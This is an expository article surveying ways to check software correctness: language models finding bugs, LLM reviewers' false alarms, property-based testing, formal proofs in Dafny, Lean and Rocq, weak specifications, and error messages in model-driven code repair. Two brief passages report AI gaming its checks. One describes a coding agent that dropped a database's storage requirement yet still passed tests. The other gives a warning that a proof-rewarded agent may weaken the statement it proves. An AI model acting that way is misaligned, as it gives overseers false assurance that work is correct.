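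These discoveries are impressive, but they resemble the informed condition more than the blind one. Rust's guarantee and the verifier's requirements are public and precise, and the researchers could name the property they wanted Claude to prove. Few payroll systems have such precise rules. A fault that code review found in Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module, is somewhat closer to an ordinary bug. The chip must load the same firmware it has just checked, but an attacker could replace the firmware between the check and the load.

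Some evidence from outside Anthropic supports this view. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports faults that Microsoft's AI-powered scanner found in code that nearly every Rust program relies on. But these faults concern memory safety, which is a universal property in Hellerstein's sense, so they are weaker evidence that models can find code that produces wrong answers.

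A counterexample has an advantage over a verdict because other people can check it. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he passed the five-line program to expert Rust developers before filing a report. Miri, a checking tool, also flags the program's use of freed memory. More candidates are awaiting expert review, so that the Rust project isn't overwhelmed with poor reports.

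### Making a model show its reasoning

Ugare and Chandra gave their agents a template, which they call semi-formal reasoning, that resembles the informal proof. An agent must state its premises and trace each test. If it concludes that two changes differ, it must name a test that shows the difference, and if it concludes that they match, it must argue that no such test exists.

With the template, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the 170 difficult pairs rose by about ten points, but the agent took nearly three times as many steps. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on pairs with the same test results, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on pairs with different results. Based on those percentages, the agent reported a nonexistent difference in about 22 cases without the template and seven with it, and missed a real difference in about 15 cases without it and 12 with it. The template therefore mostly reduced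 false alarms and helped much less with missed differences, which are the problem at issue here.

Ugare and Chandra also had agents locate faults in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The agent received a failing test but no error message, and named up to five suspect places. It succeeded if these covered all the code changed in the real fix. On 43 smaller bugs, the template raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 60.5% to 72.1%. On 90 bugs from a broader sample, Opus's rate rose from 43.3% to 47.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve (31.1% without the template, 30.0% with it).

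The extra work helped in one case from Mockito, a Java testing library, where a function called itself endlessly until the program ran out of space. The agent blamed that function when given an ordinary prompt, but with the template it traced the data back to an earlier line that had replaced a safe table entry with one that referred to itself.

The failing test gives the agent outside evidence that a fault exists and roughly what it affects. Even so, Opus 4.5 failed on more than half of the broader sample. It tended to miss faults in classes that the test never called directly and faults in numerical algorithms that require specialist knowledge. Opus 4.5 found only five of Anthropic's 21 bugs, so a current model would probably do better on Defects4J too.

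### Agents that infer properties and test them

Property-based testing checks a model's guess about what code should do by running the code. The tester states a property, such as the rule about reversing the signs in a list, and a tool generates inputs until one breaks it. Anthropic has built an agent that proposes properties for Python code and writes the tests with a tool called Hypothesis. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in widely used libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and Pandas.

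These bugs were only potential ones, and the researchers reviewed each before telling the maintainers. An agent can infer a property that nobody intended, which leads to a false alarm. It can also copy a mistake from the code into the property. Suppose it reads the faulty three-line median function and infers that the result is always an element of the list. That function passes the test on every non-empty list, while a correct one fails on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` because the median, 2.5, is not in the list.

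This approach does well, but fuzzing with model-written checks did badly on the 21 historical bugs. Differences between the programs tested probably explain much of the gap. Many Python functions accept plain numbers and lists, so random inputs reach most of their behaviour. A compressor or a database needs input with a complex structure, and a random tool may never produce the rare combination that triggers the fault.

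### Reviewers that condemn correct code

A model could find every fault in a project by flagging every line, so its rate of false alarms matters as much as the number of faults it finds. Jin and Chen measured both and found that asking models for more thorough answers often made them stricter but no more accurate.

The simplest prompt asked only whether a program met its description. The most elaborate one also asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. It led GPT-4o to reject most of the correct HumanEval programs, while the number of faulty ones it approved fell only from four to none. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a smaller shift in the same direction. On HumanEval, its approvals of faulty programs fell from 2.4% to 0.6%, while its rejections of correct ones rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Asking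 Mistral Small for an explanation, however, made it more lenient on HumanEval.

Jin and Chen used equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, which makes the problem look milder than it would often be in practice. If 100 of 1,000 programs were faulty, a reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates from the simplest prompt would reject about 98 of the faulty programs and about 236 of the correct ones, so about seven in ten of its rejections would be wrong.

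A model can also correctly reject a program but misidentify its defect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected a HumanEval program under the elaborate prompt, its explanation identified the right kind of defect only 65.0% of the time. In one example from the study, a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation correctly predicted wrong output but attributed it to missing logic rather than a single wrong value. A programmer who relied on that explanation might rewrite the loop instead of correcting the value.

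Running the code reduces the false alarms a good deal. Jin and Chen added a filter that runs both the original program and the model's proposed repair. If both pass the tests and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the filter overturns the model's rejection. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, wrongful rejections fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while approvals of faulty programs rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. But the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, so the result supports the view that models need outside evidence at least as much as the view that they can find wrong logic on their own.

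These models are all older than the ones that did well on Anthropic's 21 bugs, and newer ones may be better calibrated. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, from the database company Materialize, says that Claude Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 in limited trials but raised fewer false alarms, because it checked whether something could trigger each bug. It remains unclear whether the strongest models are better calibrated. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that a list of successes leaves out how often Mythos flagged correct code, and notes that similar models have reported plausible flaws in code that developers had already fixed.

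### The model's own code, and the faults that remain

The model did not write most of the code in these experiments. SQLite also comes with documentation, tests and years of corrections, which give a reader many clues about what each part should do. A program that a model has just written from a two-sentence request has far fewer. If the model misread the request, the names and comments it wrote will all match the misreading.

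Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, provides some practical evidence for this view. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code and also reviews the changes. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and programmers see only the findings that pass the vote. From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The process also includes ordinary tests, so the improvement can't all be credited to the model's review. The share of changes undone is also a poor measure of silent failures, because a team undoes a change only when somebody notices the harm.

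The same developer's logs, however, show that a strong model can approve code that contains serious bugs. In 51 cases, a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. These are one person's records and probably not a random sample. They also don't show how much a different model adds, because a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

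A clean review is less reassuring the more faults the reviewer misses. Suppose half of all changes contain a fault, and a reviewer catches 15 out of 21 faults, as Mythos 5.2 did, and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 changes, it would stop about 36 and pass 64, and about 14 of those 64 would still be faulty. A change that passed review would therefore have about a 22% chance of containing a fault, down from 50%. That reduction is well worth having, but someone who needs to know that a payment system is correct would want more assurance.

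Better models will lower that figure, but a list of discovered bugs cannot show that none remain. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software project into formal languages and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they caution that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct, because that depends on whether the specification and the model of the program are right.

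## The view that correctness needs a written specification and a proof

People who hold the third view want a written specification of what the program must do, precise enough for a tool to process, and a proof that the code meets it on every permitted input. A passed test shows only that the program is right on one input, and a clean review means only that a reader found nothing wrong. When a proof is required, a logic error blocks it, so the programmer gets a message about the error, much as they would for a missing bracket.

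### A specification for the median function

Dafny is a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that each function meets its specification. Here is the faulty median function in Dafny. This version expects a sorted list, which keeps the specification short.

```
method Median(s: seq<real>) returns (m: real)
  requires |s| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
  ensures |s| % 2 == 1 ==> m == s[|s| / 2]
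  ensures |s| % 2 == 0 ==> m == (s[|s| / 2 - 1] + s[|s| / 2]) / 2.0
{
  m := s[|s| / 2];
}
```

`|s|` is the length of the list. The `requires` lines are preconditions, which the caller must satisfy. Here, the list must be non-empty and in ascending order. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the function must satisfy. In this case they are the usual rules for odd and even lengths. Only the line between the braces is the program itself, and it contains the old mistake.

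Dafny turns the postconditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. As in the informal proof for the same function, the odd case holds and the even case causes the trouble. For a list of length 2*k*, the solver has to show that

*s*[*k*] = (*s*[*k* − 1] + *s*[*k*]) / 2,

which simplifies to *s*[*k* − 1] = *s*[*k*]. The preconditions guarantee only that *s*[*k* − 1] ≤ *s*[*k*]. The proof fails, and Dafny reports that it could not prove the second postcondition. A fault that produced no message in Python now produces one before the first run, and nobody had to think of trying `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

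The same mechanism deals with the empty list. Without the first `requires` line, Dafny reports that the code might look up a position outside the list. Once that line is added, Dafny rejects any code that might call the function on an empty list.

In Barr and colleagues' terms, a proof checker is an oracle that is sound relative to the specification but incomplete. A failure message means only that the solver found no proof, which sometimes happens with correct code. To be sure the code is wrong, the programmer still needs a counterexample, such as the list `[1, 2]`, for which the function returns 2 instead of 1.5.

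Language models may be well suited to writing proofs. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out that an invalid proof invented by a model does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it.

### The Stanford argument against relying on tests

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 position paper written mostly at Stanford University, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues say coding benchmarks should require proofs. They support this with a general argument about tests, an experiment and a set of real bugs.

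The general argument starts with the past shortcomings of test sets. In 2023, about a third of the HumanEval solutions that had passed the original tests failed EvalPlus's extra ones. (*Probe to Generate* cites a smaller drop, perhaps because the figures cover different models.) Later audits of SWE-bench found similar problems, and one flagged 55.36% of the solutions it examined as suspicious. Amrollahi and colleagues expect this pattern to continue because even a strengthened test set is finite.

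A short calculation shows how a rare fault survives. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction *ε* of inputs and a tester draws *k* inputs at random. The chance that all *k* tests pass is

(1 − *ε*)^*k*.

If the program is wrong on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests miss the fault about 90% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 30,000 tests, each with a known right answer. Testers don't usually choose inputs at random, though, and one who thinks of even-length lists will find the median fault immediately. This calculation applies best to faults that nobody anticipates.

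Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as some specification requires. A proof checker avoids this limit because it only has to check an argument that somebody has already found for one particular program. With this approach, some correct programs may never get a proof.

Tests can also omit a requirement. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed the tests. A specification would have exposed the change only if it included the storage requirement.

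### What the Stanford experiment measured

For the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote small functions in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, and each included a formal specification and some tests. If a function passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If those failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove that the function violated the specification for some input.

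| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Passed tests, proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Passed tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, no proof either way | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |

Of the 382 functions that passed their tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the other 316 are probably correct, but object that a user has no checked reason to trust them. The experiment shows how often evidence was missing, but it identified no wrong code that had passed the tests.

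The proof rates are also out of date. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude Code proved implementations correct for 87.5% of the problems in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. The tasks differ, and Claude Code works as an agent, whereas the Stanford models answered fixed prompts with a limit on reply length. Still, the low figures seem to reflect the models and the set-up more than any lasting difficulty. The Stanford paper anticipates this objection and argues that large, concurrent programs would be harder to prove than these small functions.

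### Merged bugs that the tests missed

The real bugs support the argument more strongly. All six come from SWE-bench, and in each case the faulty code had passed the project's own tests. At least two of the bugs cause a crash on unusual input, but others produce wrong results without an error message.

One example is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its `generate_derangements` function should list every rearrangement of a sequence in which no element keeps its place. The old code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself, so the output was right when the input was already sorted. But for the input `[1, 0]`, the code compared the candidate `[1, 0]` with `[0, 1]`, found a difference at both positions and accepted it, although neither element had moved.

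The specification, which takes one line of logic, is that any candidate the code accepts must differ from the input at every position. The repaired code satisfies it, but the old code doesn't.

Another bug is in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A function needed two rows of numbers with opposite signs, but the code supplied only one row, and Python's array library copied it into both places without raising an error.

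Amrollahi and colleagues wrote these specifications after reading the bug reports, so they knew which rule to state. Claude had the same advantage when Anthropic supplied the broken invariant. The researchers also picked the six clearest cases from about twenty attempts, and a single extra test on `[1, 0]` would have caught the SymPy fault. But the SymPy rule is the definition of a derangement, so someone could have written it without thinking of unsorted input, as they would have to do to write the test. This is probably the best reason to prefer a specification.

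However, a specification can easily be incomplete. The SymPy specification does not cover which candidates the code must accept, so a version that rejects every candidate would satisfy it. According to the paper, this omission was deliberate because each specification targets one bug.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Cost used to be the standard objection to proof. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that formal verification has until now been too expensive for almost everyone. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, set out to change that.

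The researchers began with the fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. They turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library.

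OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. In the process, Claude found and repaired hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed.

The guarantee holds only for a model of a RISC-V processor running one thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified account of how Linux behaves. It covers only the listed entry points, not faults in the physical hardware.

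A proof that code never crashes rules out loud failures, but the code can still return wrong answers. The faulty median function never crashes on a non-empty list, so it would qualify for such a proof. These proofs do exclude some silent failures, but not all, because a memory error in a C program can corrupt a result without stopping the program, and some assertions check an answer.

"Never crashes" was a natural property for the largest project to prove, because it is universal in Hellerstein's sense and the existing fuzz tests already expressed it for each library. The same researchers also had Claude prove that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, a program-specific property for which a specification already existed.

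In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further and proved program-specific security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including that an attacker who steals current keys cannot read earlier messages. People guided an agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Proof can therefore cover more than crashes, but somebody had to decide what "secure" meant before the agents could start.

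### How a specification can be wrong

The main objection to the third view is that a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. A model that misread "median" might write `ensures m == s[|s| / 2]` as the postcondition and use the same expression in the code. Dafny would accept the function even though it doesn't always return the median.

A specification can also be too weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, even for `[5, 3, 7]`, where the correct result is 7.

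In practice, the specification may be missing. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval problems in Dafny using an earlier group's method, whose example prompt contains no postcondition. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (`ensures` clause). For those programs, Dafny checked properties such as whether they finish and stay within the bounds of their lists, but not whether their answers are correct. 1,519 programs passed the original HumanEval tests, but only 1,270 passed EvalPlus's stronger tests.

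In the paper's headline figure, only 1.9% of the accepted programs count as properly tied to a specification. To be counted, a program needs a postcondition that refers to a rule defined in a separate file. The median specification above would fail this requirement even though nothing is wrong with it, so the fairer figure is the 5.3% of programs that have any postcondition.

They also tested their own system, which enforces the link. Of its fully verified Rust programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Some of those failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause.

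Preconditions cause a less visible problem when they exclude valid inputs. Adding the line `requires |s| % 2 == 1` to the median function makes Dafny accept the faulty code, because the proof now needs to cover only lists of odd length. *VERINA* (2025) reports that in one case OpenAI's o4-mini excluded valid inputs by writing "less than" instead of "at most" in a precondition.

In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, so every claim can be proved. Tolmach and Klaus describe a tool that had to formalise the false step "if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The tool declared *x* to be a whole number, and because no whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, the false step can be proved. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent whose reward depends on finishing the proof has a reason to weaken the statement.

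The Stanford reply is that proofs at least confine the problem to the specification, which people can inspect. Unless the checker itself is faulty, a useless proof can be accepted only if the specification is flawed. This seems right, but a proof also depends on assumptions outside the specification.

### Faults outside the proved part

The program lean-zip, which ten AI agents built and proved in Lean, compresses data in the widely used zlib format. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

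A programmer then tried to break it, as told in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know about the proofs, and had Claude attack the code with fuzzers. After 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It had found two faults elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives trusts the size written in the file. A 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
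- The Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, could set aside about 23 bytes for a much larger piece of data and then write past the end.

The result supports the proofs, but finding no failures through fuzzing is weak evidence that the code doesn't return wrong answers. The theorem itself is better evidence of that.

The median example has a similar gap. Dafny's `real` numbers are exact and have no upper limit, but Python's floating-point numbers have one. If both middle values are 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸, a Python version of the corrected function adds them before dividing by two, exceeds the limit, and returns infinity without an error. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to Dafny's `real` numbers.

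Larger systems have the same problem. Raft is a method that lets several computers keep identical records, and researchers proved it correct years ago. Yet Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) reports that the company keeps finding bugs in every major implementation it tests, because programmers alter the method for speed or add features that the proof doesn't cover. Tolmach and Klaus report that when another team asked Claude to model one of these implementations, it produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper.

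Antithesis used Claude Fable 5.2 to model two implementations and kept revising the models until the proofs succeeded and every test run of the real software matched. The proofs cover all behaviour of the models, but the match between model and software has been checked only by test runs. Proving the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, removes that weakness. However, both projects have so far handled only single-threaded code, and Raft depends on concurrency.

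A report by Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, says its engineers had proved, for a model of the system, that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The C++ code written later broke that rule under rare timing conditions and crashed a node on a test network. In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 could not find the fault from the code and an informal design document. Given a formal specification of the C++ function, it first produced a bogus proof sketch, and it found the fault only when the engineers asked for a counterexample. This single case suggests that much of the benefit can come from stating the rule precisely, well before anyone finishes a proof.

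### Who has to read the specification

Somebody who knows what the program is for has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what the program should do. A second model can help, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which models judging model-written specifications missed a quarter of the failures. Category Labs advises engineers to learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge a formal statement and to leave most of the proof writing to models.

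Reading a specification can be much easier than reading the code because it describes the result without the method. The lean-zip theorem is that decompression undoes compression, which a reader can grasp without knowing how either works. The theorem also stays the same when someone rewrites the code to run faster. For Signal, the specifications and processor rules run to about 26,000 lines, which is still a lot to read, but no one has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof that they support.

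Reviewing a specification isn't always less work than reviewing the code. The median specification is longer than the code it describes, and a faithful specification of a tax system might be nearly as long as the program. The person who knows the tax rules also may not be able to read a formal language such as Lean.

Worked examples can help such a reader. A correct median specification should accept 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and reject 3, and a tool can check both without anyone reading the formula. Vempaty and colleagues ran this kind of check, along with one on the preconditions, on 1,316 of their verified programs that had also passed hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed both checks, so the specification was often wrong even when the code appeared to be right.

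## How much an error message helps a model repair code

When a proof, test or run fails, the model repairing the program usually gets a message. The message can contain up to four pieces of information: that there is a fault, where it is, what kind it is, and what the program should have done. Messages about the median function vary considerably in how many of these they contain.

| What the model receives | That there is a fault | Where | What kind | What should have happened |
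|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceback for the misspelled `orderd` | Yes | The exact line | An undefined name | Probably `ordered` |
| The word `AssertionError` alone | Yes | No | A wrong result | No |
| "Expected 2.5, got 3" | Yes | No | A wrong result | Yes, for one input |
| No message | No | No | No | No |

A model could repair the misspelling without knowing what a median is, because the traceback contains the correction. The message "Expected 2.5, got 3" doesn't identify a line, but a model that also sees the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]` can work out that 2.5 is the average of 2 and 3, and that the function never averages anything. With no message, the faulty function looks the same as a correct one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which the feedback is the error trace if a program fails and the empty set if it runs, even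 when the program leaves out part of what the user asked for.

The information in a failed assertion depends on how the test is written. Python prints the line that failed, so `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` gives the model the input and the expected value, but not the function's actual output, 3. If the test builds its lists in a loop, the printed line may contain only variable names. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), an experiment on Java programs, the researchers converted their assertion scripts to a standard test format because the scripts would otherwise have told the model only whether the code passed or failed.

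### Why a crash is usually close to its cause

A fault causes a visible failure only after three things have happened. The program runs the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value or state, and the effect reaches the output. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, use this sequence to explain why models can act on a traceback more easily than on a failed assertion. Python stops at a misspelled name as soon as it reaches the line. A wrong median goes back to the caller, and perhaps through several more functions, before a test compares it with 2.5. The traceback then names the line of the test, and it would name the same line wherever the fault was. (Crashes can mislead too. In the Mockito case, the function that ran out of space was not the one that needed repair.)

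Adnan and Kuhn also measure the difference in bits. Suppose the fault is in one of *n* lines, all equally likely. Finding it takes log₂ *n* bits of information, which is 5 bits for a program of 32 lines. A verdict of pass or fail has two possible values, so it contains at most 1 bit. For a given program and failing test, the trace (the record of every variable's value at every step) determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict. It follows that

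I(*L*; verdict) ≤ I(*L*; returned value) ≤ I(*L*; trace),

where *L* is the faulty line and I is the number of bits by which the feedback reduces the uncertainty about it.

Trial and error is a slow way to make up for a poor error message. If one of 1,000 possible edits is right, identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, and a failed guess provides about 0.0014. The model has to get most of its guidance from what it has already learned about such programs, or from a better message. With a trace, the model also wouldn't have to simulate the run. A model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. However, these figures describe how much information is available, and a model may fail to use it, especially if the trace is long.

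### Repair rates for different errors

Arimbur measured how often models repair each type of error. Seven models attempted all of HumanEval and 257 problems from MBPP, with up to four rounds of repair. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt and after the last round.

| Model | HumanEval, first | HumanEval, final | MBPP, first | MBPP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 71.6 |
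| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain.

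On HumanEval, the seven models failed 229 first attempts and eventually repaired 119 of them. They repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion errors, the most common type. On MBPP, they repaired about 63% of assertion errors, perhaps because its problems are shorter and logical mistakes in them are easier to find. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to one problem in all five attempts. On another problem, Maverick's successive programs failed with an assertion error, a name error, two more assertion errors and a timeout.

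Every assertion error came from a failed test, so the 45% repair rate applies to faults that a test had already found. If a model without a test noticed a hypothetical 40% of its logic errors and repaired 45% of those, it would correct 18% of all its logic errors.

The gap between 77% and 45% is also weak evidence of how much the message itself helps. Models may make more logic errors on harder problems, and a program with an undefined name may be correct in every other respect, so it could be easy to repair even without the traceback. Errors also change type during repair. One of Scout's programs had a type error, then an assertion error, then another type error, and then passed.

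Some of the gains have little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro started low partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the researcher's code-extraction software, so later rounds gave it another chance to produce usable output. The benchmarks are also easy, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. In a small trial on 50 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, repair helped all four models tested, but the best still solved only 16%.

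The wording of the repair request also mattered. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about what the error showed and what caused it before writing a fix, two rounds of repair added 12.2 points instead of 6.7. Part of that difference may be noise, because the starting scores varied between runs, but the result suggests that models don't always use all the information in an error message.

Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, collected 150 faulty student programs written in OCaml, 50 each with syntax, type and logic errors. The nine models asked to repair them received the compiler's message for syntax and type errors. For logic errors, they received the homework question but no test results. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, cleanly repairing 82.4% of syntax errors, 80.2% of type errors and 72.4% of logic errors. The nine models'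 scores average about 63%, 58% and 53%, respectively.

The logic errors were again the hardest to repair, but the gap was smaller than in Arimbur's experiment, even though the models were given less information about these errors. One likely reason is that a homework question specifies a single function fairly completely. The models were also told that each program needed repair, so this experiment, like Arimbur's, doesn't test whether they can notice a fault.

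### Knowing only that the program is wrong

Arimbur's method goes back to Self-Debug, which Chen, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023). The model wrote a program, got feedback, and revised the program for up to ten rounds, although most successful repairs took no more than three. The feedback could be a single sentence stating that the program was wrong, or it could include the test results. In another version, nobody ran the tests, and the model had to decide whether its program was correct.

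Chen and colleagues tested these versions on MBPP and on TransCoder, a set of C++ functions to translate into Python. Codex was an early OpenAI model for code. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model and benchmark | First program | Model judges for itself | "It is wrong" | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
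| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, just telling the model that its program was wrong brought most of the improvement. Details of the failed test added only about one to two points. The exception is GPT-4 on TransCoder, where the details added 7.9 points. Over 30% of the successful repairs on that benchmark involved differences between C++ and Python, which show up more clearly when the code runs.

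Besides prompting repairs, a bare pass/fail verdict protects programs that already pass the visible tests. Codex lost 3.8 points on MBPP when it judged its own programs, because it spoiled more correct programs than it repaired. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with answer keys in experiments on self-correction. Chen and colleagues' table has no results for fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

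An accurate error message can help a model fix a crash without helping it get the right answer. In *MemShift* (2026), models wrote small programs that work on personal records, and they had up to two chances to rewrite any program that crashed or returned the wrong type of value. The interpreter's message never included the expected answer. After the rewrites, more programs ran, but no more of the records were correct. Repairing a crash can therefore leave a program that returns a wrong answer without raising an error.

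### Knowing where the fault is

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) treated finding a mistake and correcting it as separate tasks. It used 2,186 worked answers by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and following objects as people swap them. For most tasks, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each answer, and they agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

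To test correction, the researchers cut each answer off just before the marked step. PaLM 2 then wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. For comparison, they did the same from a step chosen at random. PaLM 2 corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, when it restarted from the marked step, and between 5% and 22% when it restarted from a random one. Knowing the location therefore helped more than a second try alone. Most wrong answers still stayed wrong, so the title slightly overstates the result when it claims that models can correct errors once they know the location.

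The tasks were puzzles rather than programs, and the procedure used the mistake's location to decide where to cut but didn't describe the mistake to the model. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that later models still had trouble finding errors in mathematics, even when given a correct solution.

The evidence from code is less encouraging. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, used a standard formula to estimate which line of a failed program is at fault. A line is more suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests don't:

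*s* = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*)),

where *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and *F* is the total number of failing tests. The median function defeats this formula. Suppose `[3, 1, 2]` passes and `[1, 2, 3, 4]` fails. Both tests run every line, so every line scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the formula cannot single one out.

Ties of this kind were common in Jha's experiment, but a more basic problem was that many programs had no failing test from which to compute a location. Three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters produced 488 failed programs, and 212 of them passed every test that a user could have seen. The visible tests gave a usable location for only 44 of the 488, or 9.0%.

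The number rose to 177 with a stronger set of tests that no real user would have. Jha then gave the models 16 attempts each at rewriting the suspicious lines, rewriting an equally long, randomly chosen stretch elsewhere in the program, and writing a new program. About 4% of the rewrites of suspicious lines succeeded, compared with about 1% of the rewrites of random lines and about 10% of the new programs. The advantage of rewriting suspicious lines over random ones was not statistically clear for any single model. In nearly half of the attempts on suspicious lines, the model put back exactly the code that Jha had removed.

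### Explaining the fault and showing the values

Even a complete error message can leave the model to work out why the program failed. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested how much an explanation of the failure matters. They took 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed tests from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Sixteen people wrote explanations of the failures, two per program, and GPT-4 wrote its own. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation.

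| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

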